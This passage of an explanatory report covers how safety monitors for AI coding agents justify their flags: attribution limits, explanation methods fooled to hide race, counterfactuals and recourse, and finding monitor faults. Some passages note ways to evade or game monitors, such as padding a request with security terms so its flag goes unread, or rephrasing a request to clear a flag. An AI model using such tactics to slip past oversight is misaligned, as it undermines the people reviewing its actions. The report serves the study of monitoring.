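If a monitor is non-linear, even the sign of a feature's contribution can mislead users. Suppose that security vocabulary, measured by x, adds 4x − x² to a session's score. This amount rises at first and then falls, perhaps because very technical sessions tend to be legitimate security work. A session with x = 3 scores 3 points more than a baseline with x = 0, so security vocabulary has a contribution of +3. Reducing x to 2 would raise the score by 1 point, and increasing it to 4 would lower the score by 3, although a user might infer from the positive contribution that fewer security terms would have meant a lower score.

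*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this problem is general. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the case's score and the baseline's average score. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

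The theorem considers someone who sees only a feature's attribution and has to decide between two accounts of how the model behaves near this case, for example that raising the feature would raise the score or that it would lower it. Let sensitivity and specificity be the rates at which this person correctly recognises each kind of behaviour, in the worst case over all the models that are possible. Then

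specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would do equally well.

The result depends on two conditions. The baseline must include values of the feature outside the small range that the question covers around the case. The class of possible models must also be flexible enough to behave in any given way near the case and differently elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size are. The proof uses this flexibility to build models that have the same attribution but behave in opposite ways near the case.

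A worst-case result might matter little if training rarely produced such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could show which way to change a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data but not on images.

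*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributing a score to single features fails even for some very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It proposes attributing the score to groups of features instead.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because raising a feature by a given amount always changes the score by the same amount, whatever the input. A linear monitor's contributions, together with the feature values and the baseline, therefore show exactly how the score would change if a feature changed.

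For a probe, however, this guarantee covers changes to the activations, not to the text. The probe is linear, but the language model that turns text into activations is not. Removing a sentence can change thousands of activation dimensions at once, including ones that seem unrelated to it. So if a monitor scores recorded facts, a user can tell from the contributions what would have happened had those facts been different. A probe's contributions show this only for direct changes to the activations, which no user can make.

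Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. They calculate that if a model's output changes gradually with its input, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect whether it depends on a ten-pixel watermark, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. That is a lot of computation for one flag if each run requires a large language model, but a company could do it for an occasional audit. Checking one specific edit takes only one more run.

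### Explanations that hide a factor

Someone can also deliberately make these methods fail. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided purely by race or sex but whose explanations pointed to something harmless. LIME and SHAP both change the input's features and record how the output responds. Many of the altered inputs don't resemble any real person's record, so a second classifier can learn to recognise them. The system then discriminates when it is given real people's records, but uses a harmless feature when it detects an altered input.

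On data about criminal defendants, this disguise made LIME's explanation rank an irrelevant feature first, instead of race, for every person tested. It did the same to SHAP's explanation for 84% of them, or 67% when the disguise used two irrelevant features. The versions built to fool SHAP also differed from the original discriminatory decisions in 9% to 25% of cases, depending on the dataset.

This trick doesn't work on a linear monitor whose weights are open to inspection, because anyone can compute its contributions without probing it with artificial cases. But a company could still hide a factor by using correlated features. If it didn't want to admit that writing in Russian raises the score, it could drop that feature and shift the weight to others that nearly always accompany it, such as the time zone and the keyboard layout. The monitor would flag almost the same people, and every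 stated contribution would be exact. An outside auditor would do better to translate a set of requests into Russian and compare the scores than to read the stated reasons.

### Tests of explanation tools for lenders

Lenders already buy software that finds the reasons behind complex credit models' decisions. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, evaluated such tools with FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that studies financial technology. According to FinRegLab, the evaluation covered tools from seven companies (Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) and several open-source tools.

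The study used three measures. Fidelity is whether the features a tool identifies drive the model's predictions. Consistency is whether different tools identify the same features. Usability is whether the output helps a lender meet its legal duties, such as giving reasons for a refusal.

FinRegLab's *Explainability and fairness in machine learning for credit underwriting* concludes that the tools "hold promise" overall and that guidance from regulators could make their use more consistent. This conclusion is about the tools in general, so a lender, or a company with a non-linear monitor, would still have to test its own tool on its own model.

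The workshop version of *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* reports that automated tools can improve measures of fairness by searching a range of alternative models for less discriminatory ones. These tools compare the results of whole models, so they don't depend on anyone reading a list of reasons correctly. This fits Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to measure directly what one cares about.

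The three measures would suit safety monitors too, but a suppressor could do well on all of them because it does drive the score, different tools identify it, and a company can put it in a notice. The evaluation also needs to test whether the factor is related to danger.

### A test procedure for a monitor's reasons

The five tests below cover the problems described so far. The pass marks are suggestions, not established standards, and a company should set its own pass marks before it sees the results.

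| Test | What the company does | Suggested pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Edit and rescore | Removes the named evidence from the original transcript and runs the monitor again | The score falls in 90% of cases, and the falls have a correlation of at least 0.7 with the contributions |
| Random comparison | Makes similar edits for features chosen at random from the rest of those active in the case | Editing the named evidence lowers the score more in 95% of cases |
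| Planted cue | Trains a copy of the monitor on data with a known false clue | The reasons name the clue in 95% of the flags that disappear without it |
| Retraining | Trains the monitor again on 100 resampled versions of its data | The top reason stays the same in 90% of the versions that still flag the case |
| Link to danger | Compares the factor in bad and harmless cases that the monitor wasn't trained on | The factor points towards danger, and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero |

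The edit-and-rescore test requires editing the text or the log. Changing the feature's value inside a linear monitor would lower the score by exactly the feature's contribution, so the test would only confirm the arithmetic. Editing the text also tests whether the label is right and whether the language model responds as expected. Dugan and colleagues' text detectors would meet or nearly meet the suggested correlation on peer reviews but miss it on general texts.

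The effect of removing the named evidence should be compared with the effect of random edits that remove about as much text, because almost any edit can lower a score if it makes the transcript shorter or less coherent. If removing the named evidence lowers the score by 1.2 points on average, that is strong evidence for the explanation if random edits lower it by 0.1 points, but weak evidence if they lower it by 1.0.

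**Planted cue.** With real data, nobody knows for certain what the correct reasons are, so Haufe, Wilming and colleagues recommend building data in which they are known. They add that human judgement can't replace this, because people may reject a correct explanation that surprises them or accept a wrong one that sounds plausible.

An engineer could train a copy of the monitor after adding a harmless phrase, such as "per ticket 4471", to a third of the unsafe training examples, then check whether the copy's explanations mention the phrase. The engineer should first confirm that adding the phrase to harmless transcripts raises the copy's scores, because omitting a clue that the copy never learned is not an error. A second copy, trained with the phrase in equal shares of safe and unsafe examples, shows whether the explanations mention the phrase when they shouldn't. Planted clues tend to be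 easier to spot than real ones, so a pass shows only that the explanation method can find an obvious factor.

This test is hard to pass for a probe explained through a sparse autoencoder, because the autoencoder may have no feature for the phrase. The phrase's effect will then be spread over several features with unrelated labels or end up in the unlabeled part of the score.

**Retraining.** Each new version is trained on a random sample of the original training cases, drawn with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. *Common and distinct neurofunctional signatures of dynamic naturalistic emotion regulation strategies* did this 10,000 times to find which weights in a model of brain activity were reliable, and then applied Haufe's correction. Retraining a linear probe many times takes little compute because the company can store and reuse the activations.

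The company should explain the same flagged cases with each version and count how often the top reason changes. If it sends out four reasons, it can also use Krishna and colleagues' feature agreement, which is 0.75 when two lists share three of their four reasons. It should separately count the cases that some versions don't flag, because the decision itself is unstable in those cases.

**Link to danger** is the only one of the five tests designed to catch suppressors. The backup count passes the first test easily, because setting it to its average value lowers the score from 1 to −1. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows mathematically that tests which remove or shuffle a feature can assign importance to suppressors, while Haufe's correction assigns them none. Retraining doesn't expose suppressors either. In Haufe and colleagues' simulation,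 the misleading weights were highly stable across datasets.

The comparison should use confirmed labels, because using the monitor's own flags would only show that the factor is associated with high scores. Bad cases are rare, so a company may have only a few dozen, and the confidence interval may be too wide to distinguish a suppressor from a weak but real sign of danger.

The right response to a failure depends on which test the reason failed. If single features fail the retraining test but their group passes, the company can give the group as the reason. If a reason fails the text-editing test, its label is probably wrong, and the company should correct the label or stop using it. A factor that fails only the test of its link to danger must stay on the list, because it helped cause the flag and its recorded value may be wrong. The notice should describe it as an adjustment to another factor,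 and reviewers should not count it as evidence against the user.

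## Stating what would have changed the result

Contributions show how a flagged case differs from a baseline, but a flagged person may want to know what would have had to be different for the monitor to let the case through. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced another result, for example "the monitor would not have flagged this session if the log had shown your approval".

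### Finding the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the best-known account in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, which is about automated decisions under EU data protection law. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and says it would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000. They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, find grounds to contest it, and learn what to change to get a better result in future. They argued that none of these aims requires the company to explain the model's inner workings, because a counterfactual only describes how the result depends on facts about the person.

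To find one, a computer searches for a case x′ that gets the desired result but stays close to the original case x. It minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model's output, y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between the two cases. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving away from the original. The computer repeats the search with a larger λ until the output is close enough to the target.

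A linear score doesn't need a search. If the threshold is 0 and d is ordinary straight-line distance, the smallest change that brings a score of z down to the threshold is

change = −z w / ‖w‖²

where w is the list of weights and ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares. For a change of a given length, the score falls fastest when each feature moves in proportion to its weight. Dividing by ‖w‖² makes the total fall exactly z.

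The example monitor for coding agents has weights of 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and −2.0, so ‖w‖² is 11.25. The flagged case scores 1.5. The formula lowers credentials from 0.9 to 0.63, the network call from 0.8 to 0.60 and security vocabulary from 0.9 to 0.77, and raises authorisation from 0.2 to 0.47. The new score is exactly 0, which clears the flag. But an explanation that combines small changes to four features is hard to check and harder to act on.

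Minimising straight-line distance tends to spread small changes over every feature. Wachter and colleagues instead suggest dividing each absolute change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance between a case's value and the median, and adding up the results. This favours changing only a few features. With a linear score and no limits on the values, the smallest change by this measure alters just one feature, the one with the largest weight times deviation. The method needs adjusting for a safety monitor because monitors look for rare things. If more than half of all sessions have a value of zero for credentials, the median absolute deviation is also zero, and the company can't divide by it.

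The choice of distance measure can matter a lot. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then searched for changes to each student's data that would have led to an average prediction. With unscaled straight-line distance, the search gave some students fractional or negative values for race. When the researchers allowed only the two race codes used in the data, the search produced earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Scaling each feature by its spread brought the grades back into a normal range.

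### What would have cleared the example flag

Every feature of the example monitor lies between 0 and 1, so we can test how far each one could have lowered the score.

| Change | New score | Flag? |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials from 0.9 to 0 | −0.3 | No |
| Authorisation from 0.2 to 1 | −0.1 | No |
| Network call from 0.8 to 0 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Security vocabulary from 0.9 to 0 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Network call and security vocabulary both to 0 | −0.6 | No |

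Only two changes to a single feature would have cleared the flag: lowering credentials to 0.15 or less, or raising authorisation to 0.95 or more. The network call ranks second when we compare the case with near misses, and security vocabulary ranks second when we compare it with average traffic. Removing only one of them would not have cleared the flag, though removing both would have, so a feature can contribute a lot without being decisive on its own.

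A feature that could have reversed the result can also rank low. Credentials are one of two such features, but they contribute only 0.2 against the near misses and rank third.

Contributions measured against the safest possible case, one of the earlier baselines, show which features could have changed the result on their own. Each contribution is the most that changing that feature could have lowered the score: 1.8 for credentials, 1.6 for authorisation, 1.2 for the network call and 0.9 for security vocabulary. The score was 1.5 above the threshold, so changing either credentials or authorisation alone could have cleared the flag. The safest case is the right baseline for finding these features, but a poor one for explaining why the monitor singled out this session.

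With four features, a company could list every minimal set that clears the flag: credentials alone, authorisation alone, or the network call together with security vocabulary. Any other set that clears the flag contains one of these three. A monitor with a hundred features may have thousands of minimal sets, and somebody would have to choose which ones to show. Albini and colleagues note that researchers haven't agreed on how to present several counterfactuals without overwhelming people.

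### Changes that a person can make

The smallest change on paper may be impossible in practice. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, search only among changes that the person could make. For a linear classifier f, they solve

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = desired result and a ∈ A(x)

where a is the change and A(x) is the set of changes open to a person with features x. Nobody can get younger, lose a PhD or own half a credit card, so A(x) leaves these out. Each feature can take only a limited number of values, which lets standard optimisation software find the cheapest combination. In their experiments, this took less than a tenth of a second per person.

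The software can also prove that no feasible change would alter the result. Ustun and colleagues show that even a simple linear model can leave some people without recourse if it includes a feature they can't change. A strict threshold can have the same effect.

A contractor might use an agent to test a company's defences. The agent's session scores 1 for each of credentials, the network call and security vocabulary, because the work requires all three. Without any authorisation, the session's total score is 2.5. Full authorisation lowers it only to 0.5, so the monitor still flags the session, however clearly the company approved the work. The company may want a person to look at every such session, but telling the contractor that the problem was missing approval would be misleading.

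Ustun and colleagues call a list of workable changes a flipset and suggest that lenders add one to their adverse action notices. They say that these changes aren't the principal reasons for the decision. A lender would therefore have to give both the principal reasons and the flipset.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) measured how often ordinary reasons happen to point to a workable change. A feature's responsiveness is the share of feasible changes to it that produce the desired result, once any side effects on other features are included. If every value from 0 to 1 is feasible in our example, credentials have a responsiveness of 15%, authorisation 5%, and the other two features zero. The score depends on the range of values that would work and ignores how hard they are to reach. A user with a signed approval would find authorisation much easier to fix than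 credentials, even though credentials score three times as high.

They trained models on three public credit datasets and explained each refusal with up to four factors, the number of reasons US lenders usually give. The results below are for logistic regression, with factors chosen by SHAP, the Shapley-based method described earlier. All figures are shares of refused applicants.

| Dataset | One factor could reverse the refusal | SHAP list includes such a factor | Same, after removing factors nobody can change |
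|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans (FICO) | 41.0% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 53.2% | 66.9% |

The credit models account for part of the problem. In the home equity data, 36.8% of refused applicants needed to change at least two factors together, and 22.2% couldn't get approval by any change, so no choice of separate factors would have helped them. But of those whom a single factor could have helped, about 45% received a list without one. In the German data, the lists helped nobody. These failures occur because the lists aren't designed to show what would have changed the result, not because the model is too complicated to explain, since a logistic regression has a linear score.

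More complicated models had further problems. One applicant could get a loan only if their monthly income fell by at least $581. Another, who was using 99% of their available credit, would have qualified by reducing this to 66% but not to 55%. A linear score can't have gaps like the one at 55%, because increasing a feature always moves the score in the same direction. It could still penalise a higher income if training gave income the wrong sign, but anyone who read the weights would see this.

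Cheon and colleagues would replace the usual reasons with the most responsive features. For people whose result can't change, they suggest the company could withhold the explanation and alert its developers or a regulator. This would avoid false hope, but it would harm anyone who wanted to contest the decision. If a lender recorded an applicant's age incorrectly, the applicant would need to see "age" among the reasons, even though nobody can change their age.

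A company can also estimate responsiveness for a monitor that isn't linear. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, draw random feasible changes and run the model on each one. If none produces the desired result, the number of runs needed to conclude, with an error rate of α, that fewer than a share τ would do so is

n > log α / log(1 − τ)

For α = 5% and τ = 1%, this comes to 299 runs. The result still depends on which changes the company counts as feasible, so Cheon and colleagues recommend repeating the test under different assumptions.

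### Why changing a feature differs from taking an action

Wachter and colleagues' definition holds all other features constant, which people can rarely do. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a lender that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant earning $75,000 with $25,000 in savings falls $25,000 short. In an ordinary counterfactual, they would be approved with a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 pay rise also adds $3,000 to their savings, so they would qualify with less than half the $25,000 rise in the counterfactual.

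A change can also fail because of its side effects. Suppose our user learns that raising authorisation to 0.95 would have cleared the flag. Next time, they write "I authorise you to read the login credentials and send them to the backup server". Authorisation rises to 0.95, but the sentence also raises credentials from 0.9 to 1. The new score is 0.2, and the monitor flags the session again.

Karimi and colleagues therefore work out how each action would affect the other features, then search for the one that takes the least effort. For 50 people whom a logistic regression had rated as poor risks in the German data, the changes from ordinary counterfactuals took 39% more effort on average than the actions their method found. They calculated this difference with their own model of how the features affect each other, so it is only as reliable as that model. A company that runs a monitor would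 need a similar model, for example of how asking for approval changes the rest of a session.

This objection matters less for someone contesting a flag, because correcting a false entry in a record usually leaves the other entries unchanged, as the definition assumes. But some errors affect several features. If the monitor mistook a harmless configuration file for credentials, the file may also have raised the score for security vocabulary, and the company should recompute both features.

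*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that both kinds of explanation rely on assumptions that companies rarely examine. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to an action. A borrower who needs more income might take a better-paid job, but changing jobs resets their length of employment, which may also affect the decision. If the lender mentioned only income, the borrower wouldn't know that changing jobs could count against them.

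Another assumption is that the data show how a change in one feature compares with a change in another. A year in the same job may be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. The two lenders could then recommend different changes to the same person, and neither lender's data would reflect how hard those changes are for that person.

The explanations also leave out how a change would affect the rest of a person's life. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance shouldn't stay in the old one to improve a credit application. Similarly, a user who learns that security vocabulary counts against them might describe a task less precisely and get worse work from the agent.

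Finally, the explanations assume that the model stays the same, that moving further in the recommended direction always helps, and that only two results are possible. A linear monitor satisfies the second assumption, but companies violate the first when they retrain monitors or move their thresholds. Wachter and colleagues proposed that a lender treat a counterfactual as a promise and approve anyone who makes the recommended change, even if the model has changed since. A company could hardly make that promise about a safety monitor if it had retrained the monitor because the old version missed attacks. Many monitors also have more than two possible results, so a change that avoids a block may still lead to a pause or a human review.

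Barocas and colleagues think principal reasons and counterfactuals serve different purposes. Principal reasons are the factors that counted most against a person, whether or not the person can change them. Counterfactuals tend to include whatever is easiest to change, so they can hide that a decision depended mostly on something like race. Suppose a message scored 1.5, with writing in Russian adding 1.2 points and missing approval adding 0.9, and that clear approval would have lowered the score by 1.6. The counterfactual would include only approval, although language added more to the score.

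Both kinds of explanation also leave the company to choose what to disclose. To choose well, it would have to know a lot about each person's life, and collecting that information would invade their privacy. If it offered many alternatives instead, it might reveal enough to let someone reconstruct the model. Barocas and colleagues demand that companies at least disclose how they generate their explanations. For a monitor, this would include the distance measure, the changes the company treated as feasible and, for contributions, the baseline.

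### Which errors a counterfactual exposes

Wachter and colleagues expected counterfactuals to help people contest decisions as well as change future ones. Huang and Grote test this claim by considering different kinds of error and reach a mostly pessimistic conclusion.

Counterfactuals work best for contesting discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough to demand a review. Other cases need more evidence. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs, and the hiring algorithm used his personality test results. A counterfactual could show that a better result would have got him an interview, but he would also have to show that his illness caused the poor result and that it had little bearing on the job.

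A counterfactual of this kind can be true without being the smallest change. Huang and Grote argue that if an applicant would have got the job with one more year of experience, but also if he had been white, he should be able to rely on the second fact even if the software scores the first as a smaller change. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that doesn't change the applicant's race doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

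Checking thoroughly for discrimination can take many counterfactuals. A result might have been the same if the person were white, or if they were a man, but different if they were a white man. Huang and Grote warn that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features that the company shouldn't use. Ten yes/no features can be changed in 1,023 different combinations.

A linear monitor avoids this problem. The company can set all ten features to whatever values give the lowest score and run the monitor once. If the flag remains, no combination of their values would have cleared it. But the test covers only features that the company has recognised as improper, so it would miss a monitor that used the user's time zone as a substitute for their language.

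Huang and Grote's second kind of error occurs when a model has learned a pattern that is sound in general but doesn't apply to the person it is assessing. They imagine a vegan, Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would have given a different result if he ate meat. A vegan diet often contains too little iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much. The counterfactual would help him only if he knew enough medicine to see why the pattern doesn't apply to him.

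People flagged by a safety monitor may be better able than Yaojun to contest the flag. A security contractor who learns that the flag depended on credentials knows why the job involved them and can show the contract. But an office worker whose agent ran an unfamiliar command may not know whether the command was normal.

Counterfactuals are least useful for finding errors in data or computation. Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong ratio of debt to income for her. If the bank tells her that it would have approved the mortgage had her ratio been below some limit, she can calculate that it already is. But the bank might just as truthfully mention a different factor, and then she would learn nothing about the error. Huang and Grote recommend showing people their records and asking whether the information is correct.

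In our example, suppose the monitor should have recorded 0.6 for authorisation instead of 0.2, and the network call it recorded never happened. Correcting only authorisation lowers the score to 0.7, and correcting only the network call lowers it to 0.3, so neither correction clears the flag alone. Correcting both lowers the score to −0.5, which clears it. A user who saw only the counterfactual "authorisation of at least 0.95" would conclude that even the correct value was too low, but with the recorded values they could get both errors corrected.

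Recourse and challenges also require different counterfactuals. A counterfactual for recourse has to involve features that people can change, such as experience or savings, whereas evidence of discrimination usually concerns features that they can't change, such as race or age. Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual can serve both purposes.

When any of several changes would have cleared a flag, a company that states only one can choose the one least inconvenient to itself. Huang and Grote use the term "explanation hacking", from earlier work by Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, for picking explanations that serve the decision-maker's own interests. Suppose in our example that the user approved the action in the chat and the monitor failed to count the approval. The company could say that the flag would have cleared if the agent had accessed almost no credentials. That would be true,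 but it would keep the user from discovering that the monitor had missed the approval.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's remedy is to give the explanation that best helps the person understand the decision. Huang and Grote reply that a person should be able to contest any decision that would have gone the other way if they were of another race, even if race wasn't the main reason.

### Letting the flagged person ask

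Huang and Grote propose letting people test their own counterfactuals a limited number of times. Behm could ask about the personality test first and race second, instead of being told that a PhD would have helped. People might start with the errors they think most likely, or spread their questions over different kinds of error.

The limit exists because the answers can reveal private information or the model itself. If a user could set the features of our linear monitor directly and see exact scores, five well-chosen questions would reveal all four weights and the constant. Answering only "flag" or "no flag" would reveal much less.

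People may also not know what to ask, so Huang and Grote would provide case workers to help them. The case workers would probably cost far more than the computation. In the earlier example, with 1,080 flags among 1,000,000 transcripts, five questions per flag would add 5,400 runs, about 0.5% of the monitor's normal work. Half an hour with a case worker per flag would take 540 hours.

A safety monitor is in one way easier to test than a hiring model, because its input is mostly text and a user can change a sentence and run the monitor again. This works even for probes, whose features users can't set directly. Applied to a probe, the formula for the smallest change gives only a new list of activations, which may not match any text. Wachter and colleagues warn of the same problem with images, where changes too small to notice can flip a classifier's result because the altered image no longer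 resembles a real one. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) proposes a way to turn altered activations back into text, but a company would still have to run the monitor on the new text to check that it is no longer flagged.

*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) notes that even a minor edit can drastically alter a text's meaning. For example, deleting "not" from "do not upload the keys" reverses the instruction. An edit can also make a sentence ungrammatical, and a monitor might then respond to the strange wording instead of the intended change. When *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) changes a noun's gender, it also changes the words that depend on the noun, because changing the noun alone may leave the sentence ungrammatical.

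Language models could write the edits, but they aren't reliable at it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has a model classify a text, make the smallest edit that should reverse the answer, and then classify the edited text. In a similar test, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found a trade-off between reversing the model's answer and keeping the edit small. When the models weren't asked to keep edits small, they made large ones that reversed the answer but showed little about where the decision boundary lies. A user could likewise clear a flag by rewriting the whole request as a question about gardening, without learning what triggered it.

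Repeated attempts don't necessarily help. *iFlip* (2026) gives a language model feedback on each edit and asks it to try again. In one example, the model has to edit a sentence about a man making designs in the dirt so that it contradicts a description of the scene. The second attempt, about a man cleaning a carpet indoors, succeeds. The third attempt fails because it adds a second man, who is making designs in the dirt outside. The fourth keeps both men, adds a comment that this contradicts the original scene, and also fails. The company should keep the smallest edit that works, even if there are later attempts.

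One successful edit is also weak evidence of what caused the flag, since almost any rewording can lower a score. A user who suspects that writing in Russian caused the flag should compare, say, five Russian versions of the request with five English ones. A limit of five questions would rule this out, so it would make sense to count the whole comparison as one question.

When testing a change to an agent's transcript, the user has to decide whether to keep the agent's actions the same. Adding an approval to the start of the transcript and rescoring the same actions tests whether the monitor would have flagged them with that approval. Rerunning the agent with the approval in its instructions tests whether it would have behaved differently. Someone contesting a flag needs the first test, because the dispute is about what the agent did. In a cascade, the edited transcript should go through every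 stage, since a lower score from the probe doesn't show whether the final monitor would have flagged it.

Adding "the client approved this test" may clear the flag, but anyone can type that sentence. The result shows that the decision depended on approval, but the reviewer still has to see the contract. This meets what Huang and Grote call the triggering standard, because it identifies one checkable fact that could reverse the decision.

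## Using explanations to find faults in the monitor

The reasons for a single flag can help a user or reviewer with that case. An engineer who maintains the monitor has thousands of flags and wants to know which mistakes it keeps making. Counting how often each reason appears across many flags can show the engineer where to look, but finding and fixing the fault takes further tests.

### Counting reasons over many flags

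The engineer starts with flags that reviewers have upheld or overturned, computes the contributions for each one against the same fixed baseline, and records the top reason. The engineer then counts how often each reason comes first among the upheld flags and among the overturned ones. If one reason dominates the overturned flags, the engineer reads some of those transcripts and forms a hypothesis about the fault. The engineer can test it on pairs of transcripts that differ only in the suspected cause. If the results support the hypothesis, the engineer changes the features or the training data, retrains the monitor and measures its errors again.

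Suppose reviewers have checked the 1,080 flags in the earlier example, of which 80 were true and 1,000 false.

| Top reason | True flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vocabulary | 8 | 600 | 1.3% |
| Anything else | 72 | 400 | 15.3% |
| All flags | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |

Security vocabulary comes first in the explanations for 60% of the false flags and 10% of the true ones. A reviewer would have to read an average of 76 flags with security vocabulary listed first to find a correct one, compared with about seven of the others. The monitor may be mistaking ordinary security work for attacks.

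The difference here is far too large to be chance, but smaller counts can mislead. If a feature comes first in only 12 flags, there is about a 40% chance that all 12 will be false even if the feature has nothing to do with the errors, because most flags are false. With a hundred features, several would seem linked to errors by chance. To guard against this, the engineer can look for patterns in half of the flags and check them in the other half. It also helps if reviewers judge each flag before they see the reasons. Otherwise they may dismiss flags because of the top reason, and the table will partly reflect the reviewers' habits.

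Named features can suggest a fault that nobody had thought of. Dugan and colleagues describe earlier work that used SAE features to generate hypotheses about other kinds of text. In restaurant reviews, for example, a feature for mentions of food safety predicted lower ratings.

The company could use the table immediately by putting flags attributed mainly to security vocabulary at the back of the queue. Reviewers would then find 72 of the 80 true cases by reading 472 flags instead of 1,080. But an attacker who learned of this rule could fill a request with security terms so that its flag went to the back of the queue and was not read.

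### What the counts leave out

Deleting the security vocabulary feature might not remove all of the 600 false alarms and eight true ones for which it was the top reason, because a top reason isn't always decisive. The four-feature monitor described earlier would still have flagged its example case without the security vocabulary. Deleting the feature could also clear true flags for which it was the second or third reason.

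Retraining changes the other weights too. In that monitor, credentials and security vocabulary had identical values in the flagged case, in average traffic and among the near misses. If they matched in every session, training without the vocabulary feature could raise the weight on credentials from 2.0 to 3.0 and leave every score unchanged. The monitor would then raise the same false alarms with a different top reason. Real features overlap less than this, so some false alarms would probably disappear. If the feature is a suppressor, deleting it could create new false alarms. The engineer can find out the effect of removing a feature only by retraining the monitor and counting its errors on cases it wasn't trained on.

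The table also leaves out missed cases, because unflagged transcripts get no list of reasons and no review. In this example, 20 of the 998,920 unflagged transcripts are bad, so an engineer who read 1,000 unflagged transcripts at random would have about a 2% chance of finding a bad one. User reports, a second monitor with a different design, or specially written test cases are more likely to reveal missed cases.

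### Testing the suspected cause

To test the hypothesis about security vocabulary, the engineer could rewrite some of the falsely flagged sessions in plainer words and run the monitor again. The engineer should also do this with sessions that reviewers confirmed as bad. If the monitor stops flagging those too, it depends on the vocabulary to catch attacks, and giving the vocabulary less weight would reduce false alarms but cause more missed attacks.

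In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated most of this procedure for text classifiers, starting from the training data instead of from flags. A language model read unlabelled examples and proposed superficial patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. The researchers kept the patterns that were associated with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then edited each pattern out of real examples without changing their meaning, and the researchers measured how much the classifier's prediction moved. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 still had the correct label.

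They tried this on classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns associated with a label, a classifier built on the language model BERT relied on nine, and one built on RoBERTa relied on six. Neither relied on an "always" or "every" in the first sentence paired with a "never" or "no" in the second, although this pattern was strongly associated with contradiction (an odds ratio of about 10). So a strong association between a pattern and a label in the data doesn't show that a model uses the pattern.

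An engineer who starts from a linear monitor's contributions already knows that the feature affected the score, but the edits are still necessary because the feature's label may misdescribe what the feature responds to. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can change more than the pattern and that they often removed several patterns together, so the measured effect may overstate the importance of any one pattern.

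They also tested repairs on a classifier of toxic comments. Six of the ten patterns they found in it involved words for groups such as religions or races. They divided the test comments by whether each was toxic and which of eight groups it mentioned. Retraining the classifier's last layer on examples balanced across the patterns raised accuracy on the subset where it did worst from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

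When Ravuru and Srivastava used a different repair method with their patterns instead of a list of single words, the classifier wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments about each of the eight groups but missed more toxic ones. An engineer who looked only at overturned flags would have counted this as an improvement.

### Do people notice planted faults?

The engineer's procedure relies on people recognising a fault when they look at the reasons. Researchers have tested whether people do this by planting faults in models and asking people to judge the models using explanations.

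In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) studied four kinds of fault in image classifiers: a misleading background, wrong labels in the training data, weights reset by accident, and images unlike those the model was trained on. To create the misleading background, they placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained model could tell the two backgrounds apart 97% of the time with no animal in the picture.

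The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of an image affected the prediction. They highlighted the background, but they were much less useful for finding wrong labels, because the heat map for a mislabelled training image looked much the same as the one from a model trained with the correct label. Some methods also produced nearly the same heat map after the researchers randomly reset the weights in the network's upper layers.

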